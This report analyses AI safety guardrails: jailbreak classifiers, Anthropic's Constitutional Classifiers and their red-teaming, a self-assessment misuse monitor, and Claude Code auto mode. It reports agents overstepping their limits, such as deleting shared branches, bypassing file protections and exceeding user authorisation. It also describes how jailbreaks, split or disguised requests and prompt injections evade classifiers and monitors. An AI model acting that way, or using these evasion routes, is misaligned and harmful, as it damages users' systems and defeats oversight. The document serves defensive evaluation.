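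Treating unfamiliar prompts as attacks also risks blocking honest customers who write in unusual ways. During the update tests, AdaptiveGuard learned only from unfamiliar prompts that really were jailbreaks, but a deployed version would also receive prompts from these customers. One of the ten jailbreak types consisted of harmful requests translated into Zulu, and a guard that learned to block those might also block a Zulu speaker's question about a toll. An operator could reduce this risk by having someone review unfamiliar prompts before each update, though this would slow the process somewhat.

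### A store of known attacks

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining. It stores about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts, summaries of 30 research papers on jailbreak methods, and about 900 model replies to successful jailbreaks. It first compares an incoming prompt with the stored prompts. If there is no close match, a language model compares the prompt with the summaries. A prompt that passes both checks goes to the assistant, and the system then compares the assistant's reply with the stored replies.

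The system updates itself by collecting new datasets and papers from the web. Also, when the last check catches a reply to a prompt that earlier checks missed, the system adds that prompt to the store. Starting with an empty store and adding only these missed prompts, it raised the share of jailbreaks it caught at the input from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attacks.

Most of that speed came from attacks that reuse a template, since one stored example resembles all the others. The system learned much more slowly from two methods that rewrite each prompt repeatedly. When its store was filled with examples in advance, it caught 93.9% of jailbreaks aimed at one older model, but only about 76% to 78% of those from these two methods.

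The feedback also depends on the last check catching what the earlier ones missed. Chang and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks that had definitely produced harmful replies. The input checks missed 13.7% of them, and the last check caught only 15.9% of those misses. The other 84% would never have entered the store through feedback. The system therefore learns least from the attacks that are hardest to recognise, although new datasets and papers may fill some of the gaps.

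GuardrailAgent wrongly blocked 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for the latest LlamaGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. One of the blocked prompts asked for a one-day tour of Rome. It resembled a stored "jailbreak" that was actually a request for a travel itinerary. The system had taken that entry from a public collection without human review. For an airline or a travel agent, one such entry could block harmless requests from many customers. The entry would be easy to delete, whereas a similar error in a retrained classifier is much harder to find and remove.

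The researchers did not measure forgetting, but the store should forget less than a retrained classifier because adding an entry doesn't erase earlier ones. However, a harmless prompt is more likely to resemble an entry in a larger store, and the 1.6% was measured at only one store size. The checks are also slow, averaging 6.8 seconds for a prompt and another 3.6 for a reply, compared with about a hundredth of a second for AdaptiveGuard.

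Chang and colleagues also tested attacks designed to evade the comparison with stored prompts. They reworded jailbreaks until 16.1% no longer matched any stored prompt, but only 3.3% got past all the input checks. Only 1.4% produced a harmful reply, compared with 4.9% before the rewording. This is encouraging, but the attack was adapted to only one of the checks. The researchers also tested the guardrail with old models, which they had chosen for their weak built-in refusals.

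### Does a fast response lower the risk?

OpenAI's claim is plausible even if new injections keep appearing. The average number of attacks usable at any moment is the rate at which outsiders find them multiplied by how long each keeps working. If outsiders find two a month and each works for 30 days, about two are usable at any moment on average. Cutting their lifetime to three days would reduce the average to 0.2, even if new attacks were no harder to find. Outsiders may never be able to use the attacks that OpenAI finds and fixes first.

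But a fast response only stops attacks sooner if someone notices them, and a successful injection may leave no obvious trace. Retraining is also less certain than fixing an ordinary software bug, which a programmer can often do by removing the faulty line. Retraining only makes a model less likely to follow a type of injection, and it may introduce a new weakness. If OpenAI's attacking model repeats its strategies, as RL-Hammer and PISmith seem to have done, an update could look more thorough than it is.

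A deployed system's failure rate over a series of updates would settle the matter. A company could attack every version with the same budget, develop new attacks for each one, and publish the results with the share of ordinary tasks completed. It could also report how many confirmed injections it found per million sessions in real use. Anthropic's figures for the old and improved safeguards of its browser extension cover only one update and come from a test. A longer series would be easier to produce for a moderation classifier, which does one narrow job, than for an agent that visits different web pages every day.

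The laboratory results support parts of OpenAI's approach. Retraining on varied attacks made small agents much harder to hijack, and separate guardrails learned to recognise some new jailbreaks from a handful of examples. None of these experiments tested a system over repeated rounds against attackers who were also improving. An operator should therefore install such updates promptly but still limit what an agent can do if an injection succeeds.

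## Anthropic's classifiers for harmful requests

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check conversations with its Claude models and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They add to Claude's trained refusals, which can weaken in long conversations. Anthropic has rebuilt this guardrail several times as attackers found weaknesses, and has published measurements along the way.

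Sharma, Tong and colleagues described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025). They wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, where a single way of prompting gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. They reasoned that an untrained person trying to make a weapon would need reliable help with many separate steps, so a jailbreak that worked on only one question would be much less useful.

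### Written categories and generated examples

The "constitution" in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) is a plain-English list of allowed and forbidden categories of content. The paper gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. The chemical-weapons list forbids help with acquiring, producing or dispersing the chemicals under the strictest international controls. The allowed categories, which include school chemistry, common medicines and cleaning products, teach the classifiers which requests to leave alone.

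A language model without refusal training then writes questions for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rewords these examples and puts some in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model generates new attacks. The researchers add ordinary harmless requests and train two classifiers on the combined data.

The input classifier reads the user's message. The output classifier estimates, after every token of Claude's answer, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops mid-sentence. This could still leave harmful text on the screen, but it did so in only 1.17% of 10,000 jailbreak attempts in a test.

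### What the first version withstood

Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. Nobody found a jailbreak that made the prototype answer all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but the cause was a fault in the surrounding software, not in the classifiers.

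The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too many for a usable product. The 3,000 hours of red-teaming therefore tested a much stricter system than Anthropic could deploy.

Sharma and colleagues also measured how much protection each layer of the prototype added, using a sample of the red-teamers' prompts. About 14% of the prompts succeeded against Claude's trained refusals alone, 2% when the researchers added the input classifier, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that the input classifier missed. However, these were saved prompts, so the red-teamers had not had a chance to adapt them to each combination of layers.

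To make a usable version, the researchers expanded the list of allowed categories, reset the thresholds and trained smaller classifiers. They tested it on generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons, whose success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. The refusal rate on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which Anthropic notes was not statistically significant. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

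In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration of its classifiers to the public for a week. The 339 participants who got an answer to at least one of its eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got detailed answers to all eight, one with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration favoured the attackers because a program immediately graded the answers they obtained and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

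Willison criticised the focus on universal jailbreaks, arguing that one that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues offer a simple calculation in support of their choice. Suppose a safeguarded model gives an attacker a full answer for 60% of the steps in a process and a partial one for the other 40%. A full answer lets him complete a step 95% of the time, and a partial one 50%. His chance of completing each step is then

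0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.77

compared with 0.95 if the model has no safeguards. Over 50 steps, his chance of completing the whole process falls from about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) to about two in a million (0.77⁵⁰).

The researchers call this an illustration, and it assumes that he can't retry a failed step. The illustration also shows that Willison's objection is strongest when the harmful task has a single step, because the same safeguards then reduce the chance of success only from 95% to 77%.

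### The system of January 2026

Further red-teaming exposed a weakness in judging the input and output separately. An attacker could break up a request so that no part looked harmful, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the question. These attacks made the model less capable. On a test of advanced science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find others that weaken the model less.

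Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. This took more computation, so they added an earlier check that needs much less.

1. **Probe.** As Claude generates each token, it calculates a large set of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results. A higher total means that the exchange is more likely to be harmful.
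2. **Smooth.** Software averages the probe's score over recent tokens, so that one unusual word doesn't trigger an alarm.
3. **Escalate.** If the smoothed score passes a threshold, the software sends the exchange to the exchange classifier. This happened with about 5.5% of traffic. Everything else continues without further checks.
4. **Judge.** The exchange classifier, a separate model trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the question and answer together.
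5. **Combine.** The software calculates the final score as 0.55 × the probe's score + 0.45 × the classifier's score, and the system refuses the request if that total is too high.

Suppose a toxicology student's question gets a score of 2 from the probe and −3 from the classifier. The final score is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−3) = −0.25. If the threshold were zero, Claude's answer would continue, even though the probe alone would have stopped it.

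Combining the two scores helps because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On about 7,000 saved exchanges from red-teaming, their scores were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers. The probe and a small classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than a pair of separate classifiers. Since the probe works from Claude's activations and the classifier from the text, this supports choosing layers that inspect different things. The researchers picked the best weights for combining the scores using the same exchanges they tested on, which may exaggerate the benefit a little.

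Unlike simple stacking, the staged arrangement lets through any attack the probe misses, because the exchange classifier runs only if the probe's score reaches the threshold. The first threshold therefore has to be low enough to escalate nearly all attacks, which means it also escalates many innocent requests. Out of a million exchanges, about 55,000 go to the second stage, and the system refuses only about 500.

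### Where the savings come from

The average cost of a two-stage check is

cost of stage one + (share escalated × cost of stage two)

Cunningham and colleagues first built a version in which stage one was a separate language model that used about a third as much compute as stage two and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If checking one exchange at stage two takes 1 unit of compute, the average exchange takes 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or about 0.43 units. The system uses less than half the compute of running stage two on everything, and stage one accounts for about 77% of what it uses.

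Most of the remaining computation was therefore in the screening model, and the probe removes almost all of it by reusing activations that Claude has already calculated. For a medium-sized open model, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Because the first stage uses almost no computation and the system escalates 5.5% of traffic, average computation falls to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the earlier version's. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the whole system adds about 1% to computation.

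### Three new designs compared

The researchers compared the old pair of classifiers with three new designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (old system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per million attack queries | Refusals per million requests |
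|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 | 730 |
| Exchange classifier on all traffic | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 380 |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 360 |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 500 |

The reduction in compute is large and convincing. The robustness ranking is much less certain because it depends on a handful of discovered vulnerabilities. If the final system had been as easy to break as the old one, red-teamers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The data can't show that the final system is more robust than the two designs before it.

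For the last two designs, Anthropic also raised the maximum reward to $35,000, replaced four of the contest's eight questions, and gave participants practice questions with marking schemes. Those changes probably helped the attackers, so they don't explain the lower rates. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the design with two separate classifiers in sequence.

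### Five hundred refusals in a million

In a shadow deployment in December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues found that the final system refused 0.05% of requests, or 500 per million. A shadow deployment runs a system on real traffic, normally without acting on its decisions. The final system refused about 120 to 140 more requests per million than the two designs before it. The switch to screening that uses less compute may have caused these extra refusals, but the tests took place at different times, so changes in the traffic could also explain them.

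The paper doesn't report how many of the 500 refusals were justified. Some of the users may have wanted help with a weapon, so the number of honest users refused could be anywhere from close to zero to 500. Anthropic describes the same 0.05% as refusals of "harmless queries", but the paper counts all refused queries.

Anthropic also describes the 0.05% result as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38% in 2025. The 0.38% figure came from a small sample of conversations and was not statistically significant. The drop is about 32% when compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the old design.

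False positives probably don't affect all users equally. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, and the later paper found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The rate for chemists could therefore be much higher than the overall rate of 0.05%.

### Updating the rules

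Anthropic can cover a newly dangerous subject by adding it to the constitution, generating new examples and retraining the classifiers. When attackers find a new disguise for a familiar subject, it can apply that disguise to the training examples. Staff don't have to collect and label many real attacks before making either change. They can also read the constitution's categories to see what they have told the classifiers to block, which is harder to work out from labelled examples.

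More training examples would not have fixed every weakness. A classifier that reads only the answer can't learn to recognise harmful content if the disguise makes sense only alongside the question, so Anthropic had to change what the classifier reads.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that American and British government testers found blind spots, which led to targeted improvements in the company's filters. Anthropic has also proposed watching for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, since they may be developing an attack.

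### Results since January 2026

In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported what it believed was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The institute has jailbroken every model it has tested, but it says some safeguards now take more time, effort and expertise to break.

Anthropic made its filters stricter in June when it released Claude Fable 5. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* explains that Fable shares the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic decided in April not to release to the public. Fable's filters cover cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry. When they flag a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

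Falling back to a weaker answer annoys users less than a refusal, so a developer can tolerate more false positives. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic expected the fallback to affect fewer than 5% of sessions, and that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz triggered it with standard cancer terminology. Understanding AI triggered it by asking "What is protein?", though the same question soon got a normal response. The 5% is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests, but honest users were clearly noticing the filters.

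Despite the filters, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Amazon researchers had identified a cybersecurity risk. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added new guardrails, and Fable returned the next day. RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026) reports that some routine coding and debugging requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8.

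Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Mythos. According to Willison, it described the jailbreak behind the government's order as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Even so, the company lost the use of its newest models for more than two weeks. The episode supports his criticism from 2025, at least for hacking, where help with a single step may be enough to cause harm. It is weaker evidence about the weapons classifiers, because the risk concerned cybersecurity.

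Since June, Anthropic has also run a monitoring layer that doesn't block anything. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain that after each answer, software prompts the Claude model that wrote it to assess whether the request may have been harmful, what kind of harm was involved and how urgently a person should review the conversation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

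On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they exclude harmful conversations that both missed. The false-positive rate was 1%, or 10,000 per million harmless conversations. That would be far too many to refuse, but it is more manageable when a flag leads only to a possible review. Zhang and colleagues say self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed and has helped them improve their other classifiers.

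The monitor is vulnerable to manipulation because the model assessing a conversation reads any text written to manipulate it. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the monitor may miss harm, especially when users try to evade safeguards. The company still relies on its real-time classifiers to block requests.

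### Why refund rules are different

According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, the company's classifiers "focus narrowly on specific harms". The list of dangerous chemicals changes slowly and is the same for every customer, so one set of classifiers can protect all of Anthropic's traffic. Fare conditions differ between airlines and may change several times a year. To enforce them with classifiers, each airline would have to write its own categories, generate examples, retrain and test again after a change in policy.

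Anthropic can also spread the expense over millions of users. It paid $95,000 in rewards and survey fees for the first red-teaming programme, not counting researchers' time or the computing needed for training. Few operators could justify spending this much to protect a refund policy, but a bank might to protect an assistant that can move money.

Most operators couldn't build the probe, because it needs the model's activations, which a company renting a model over the internet normally can't get. An operator running an open model on its own computers could train one, but would still have to decide what it should detect.

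That is difficult because many business rules depend on facts outside the conversation. Whether a promised refund breaks the rules, for example, depends on the booking record, while instructions for making a nerve agent are harmful whoever asks. A single mistake also matters more, because one wrongly paid refund is a complete violation, whereas one answer about chemistry is only part of what someone needs to make a weapon.

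The staged design itself should be easier to reuse, and it could reduce the delay that a verifier like PolicyGuide's adds to a conversation. An airline could use a lightweight first check to find replies that mention money, eligibility or deadlines, and send only those to a verifier along with the policy and the customer's booking. The first check would have to err toward flagging too many replies, because the verifier can't correct a false promise it never receives.

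## Claude Code's automatic approval of agent actions

Anthropic uses a similar two-stage check to decide whether Claude Code, its programming agent, may carry out an action. Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and it originally asked for approval before doing either. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people who approve many requests a day stop paying close attention to them.

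Developers could already avoid approval requests by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach, but a sandbox takes work to configure and interferes with tasks that need the network. They could also turn approvals off, which left nothing to stop a harmful command. Auto mode is a third option, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a research preview on 24 March, and the company opened it to all users on 10 July.

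### When an agent does more than the user asked

Anthropic calls an agent overeager when it understands the user's goal and is trying to help, but goes further than the user would approve. In one example, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a project's code). The agent found branches on the shared server whose names matched a pattern, then issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, and the deletion was irreversible.

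*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) distinguishes overeagerness from scheming. Many field reports of agents overstepping may be cases of overeagerness. Overeagerness involves no attacker, but a prompt injection could lead an agent to issue the same deletion command. Auto mode evaluates the action regardless of its cause, so Anthropic expects one guardrail to help against both failures. The company tuned the classifier to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because its internal tests had produced examples of both.

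In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents overstep when no approval system is running. They wrote 500 harmless tasks that each contained a trap. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds junk files and the only copy of passwords for a live system. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model and the product. OpenHands, an agent that stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model. These rates don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks in which a reckless agent would do more damage than a cautious one.

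Claude Code's overeager rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the researchers deleted the part of the request specifying what the agent could touch. Most users never write such instructions, so the agent usually has to guess what is allowed.

Written prohibitions don't work equally well on every model. Lim and Neo took 100 real programming sessions and had another model continue each one towards a situation where the agent might overstep. In one situation, the agent had to edit a file protected against changes. When the project's standing instructions explicitly prohibited bypassing the protection, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro entirely stopped bypassing it, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 continued to do so. An operator who uses a model like Kimi K3 needs a check outside the model.

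### The two layers

One layer of auto mode screens what the agent reads. When a tool returns a web page, a file or the output of a command, a probe scans the text for instructions that look like an injection. If it finds any, the agent still receives the text, but with a warning to be suspicious of it and keep to the user's request.

The other layer judges what the agent is about to do.

1. Actions that only read or search run without review, as do actions that the user has specifically allowed. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip review, because developers can check them later with version control, software that records each change to a project.
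2. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to the classifier, a separate language model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools returned.
3. The classifier's first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it would block the action, a second stage reasons about the same input and makes the final decision.
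4. If the second stage blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't influence its decision, and hides tool output to keep out injected text. Without this text, the classifier can't always determine whether the agent looked up a detail or made it up, such as the job ID when a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123. But when Anthropic tried including the hidden text, the classifier did worse on overeager actions.

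An injection would therefore have to get past both a probe that scans the hostile text and a classifier that never receives that text. Anthropic's March figures cover only the classifier, so they don't show how often an injection gets past both.

Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, describes several later rules. If a user tells the agent "don't push", meaning not to send its changes to the shared server, the classifier treats this as a reason to block any push. But the classifier finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, so compaction can remove the instruction, much as Summer Yue believed had happened with her inbox. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a deny rule, which Claude Code enforces in every mode.

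### What Anthropic measured in March

The March post reports how often the classifier made each kind of error. The first column of results covers 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, and the second covers 52 overeager actions from real sessions. For the third, Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to send private data to outsiders.

| Classifier | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data-theft attempts missed |
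|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false positives, but it also lets through about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage would have blocked.

The 17% miss rate comes from 9 misses in only 52 overeager actions. If those actions were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample wasn't random, because it included only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, and so excluded those nobody noticed. The 5.7% is more precise, with a range of roughly 4% to 7%, but it applies to attacks that Anthropic generated itself.

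The 0.4% false-positive rate adds up over a long session. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block in 200 reviewed actions is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. This would be a serious problem if each block ended the session, but the agent can try another method, so a wrong block usually leads to just one retry.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm. Under the stricter standard in the current documentation, a user who wants to lift a block must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose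 history the agent will overwrite.

Anthropic wrote that the 17% miss rate was a substantial improvement for people who had turned approvals off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who checked every action carefully.

### Independent tests of unclear requests and hidden effects

The classifier did much worse when researchers deliberately made the limits of a request unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 administrative requests, such as cancelling "my stale job" on a system where similar jobs belonged to other people. In auto mode, the agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 exceeded what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of these (81.0%).

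Of the 253 actions, 93 (36.8%) were edits to project files, which the classifier does not review, and 51 of those edits were unauthorised. The classifier reviewed the other 91 unauthorised actions and allowed 64 of them (70.3%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 authorised actions it reviewed (31.9%), so making it stricter would not have solved the problem.

Ji and colleagues caution that their results aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side to make the decisions difficult. Their simulation also made file edits unusually dangerous, because files in the project folder stood in for live systems such as cloud storage, and editing a file counted as deleting the stored data. Version control can restore an ordinary source file, but the exemption is riskier for a company whose project files control live systems.

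The overall benefit in this test was small. The agent completed 42 of the 128 requests safely in auto mode and 38 with no approval system. One team ran each request once on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the difference of four could be due to chance.

A classifier also may not be able to predict what a command will do from its text alone. Developers often rebuild a program with one short command whose steps are in a separate file. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that the same command could delete temporary files in one project and the entire source code in another. Their system, Caper, first runs each command in a sandbox with no network access and records what it changes. A language model then compares those changes with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

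The researchers compared approval systems on two sets of tasks. In SABER, the request is legitimate, but the agent causes harm if it carries it out carelessly. In the other set, which the researchers built, the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file.

| Approval system | SABER tasks ending in harm | Hidden-harm tasks ending in harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% |
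| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% |

In this test, auto mode's classifier ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model, so the results test auto mode's design but don't give an error rate for Anthropic's product. The run with no approval system also used different agent software, so only the last two rows are directly comparable. That comparison strongly supports checking effects when the danger is in code the classifier never reads. However, Caper can't undo a sent email or a payment. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by blocking network access during the trial run, but many real tasks need the network. They did not test Caper against an attacker who tried to evade it.

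### Human approval compared with the classifier

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), posted on 7 August, announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. The documentation now lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations with special settings for health data.

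By August, users were approving 97% of requests. Most requests are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users were careless. To test their attention, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a programming study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), and auto mode blocked the same commands 937 times (89%).

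Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that it allowed 6 that testers refused.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring the testers to approve every action as well would have added almost nothing as a second layer. Auto mode stopped 937 commands and missed 116. The testers refused only 6 of the 116, which would have raised the total stopped to 943. If human and automated errors had been independent, they would have refused about 16.

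Fatigue probably explains part of the testers' poor performance. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't say how many different dangerous commands it used, or how often either side blocked safe ones during the study. These gaps make the exact rates uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 13.6% and 89%.

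The result applies to people who must approve one command after another. When Claude Code asks users to approve whole plans, they reject 39% of them. Many of those rejections may concern style or approach more than danger, but people evidently do read some requests. An operator could reserve human approval for a few consequential decisions and let software handle the routine ones.

Many developers had already weakened manual approval. In June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started with approvals turned off, and nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. The new default adds a check for these developers. It could instead harm the careful reviewer Anthropic described in March, but that reviewer can still return to manual approval.

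Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is consistent with the experiment, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference, because users choose their own mode and those who choose manual approval may do riskier work. Another limitation is that a language model graded the sessions.

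Anthropic also updated the classifier after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks inserted into records of real programming sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks and withheld others. The update mainly gave the classifier more information, such as whether a project is public. Apollo then tested the updated classifier on the withheld attacks. It caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because Anthropic had not seen the withheld attacks, this is better evidence of a real improvement than a retest on the shared ones would have been, although it covers only one update.

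### The injection test with no successes

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test for prompt injection. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios containing hidden instructions for an agent to do something irreversible, such as sending out private data or committing fraud, and ran each scenario ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

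The 720 attempts are not 720 independent pieces of evidence, because repeating a scenario gives little information about how the agent would do in a different one. If auto mode failed in 4% of similar scenarios, a random sample of 72 would still contain no failures about 5% of the time (0.96⁷² ≈ 0.05). The data are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 4% over similar scenarios. Treating all 720 attempts as independent would lower that limit to about 0.4%, which is too optimistic.

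The test also can't show how much auto mode helped, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models rarely succeeded even without it. With approvals turned off and no added safeguards, these attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, or about 2 times in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. The test gives better evidence for a similar guardrail from OpenAI. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer.

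Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and did not revise them for the models it tested. The result therefore shows strong resistance to unfamiliar attacks but doesn't cover an attacker who adapts to auto mode. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study of testers. He also asks for more independent confirmation of the injection results.

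The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger later got Claude Code to run an attacker's code in auto mode, and that Anthropic told him the behaviour was working as designed. That reply is consistent with the documentation, which warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Developers can also run auto mode inside a sandbox to limit the damage from harmful actions the classifier misses.
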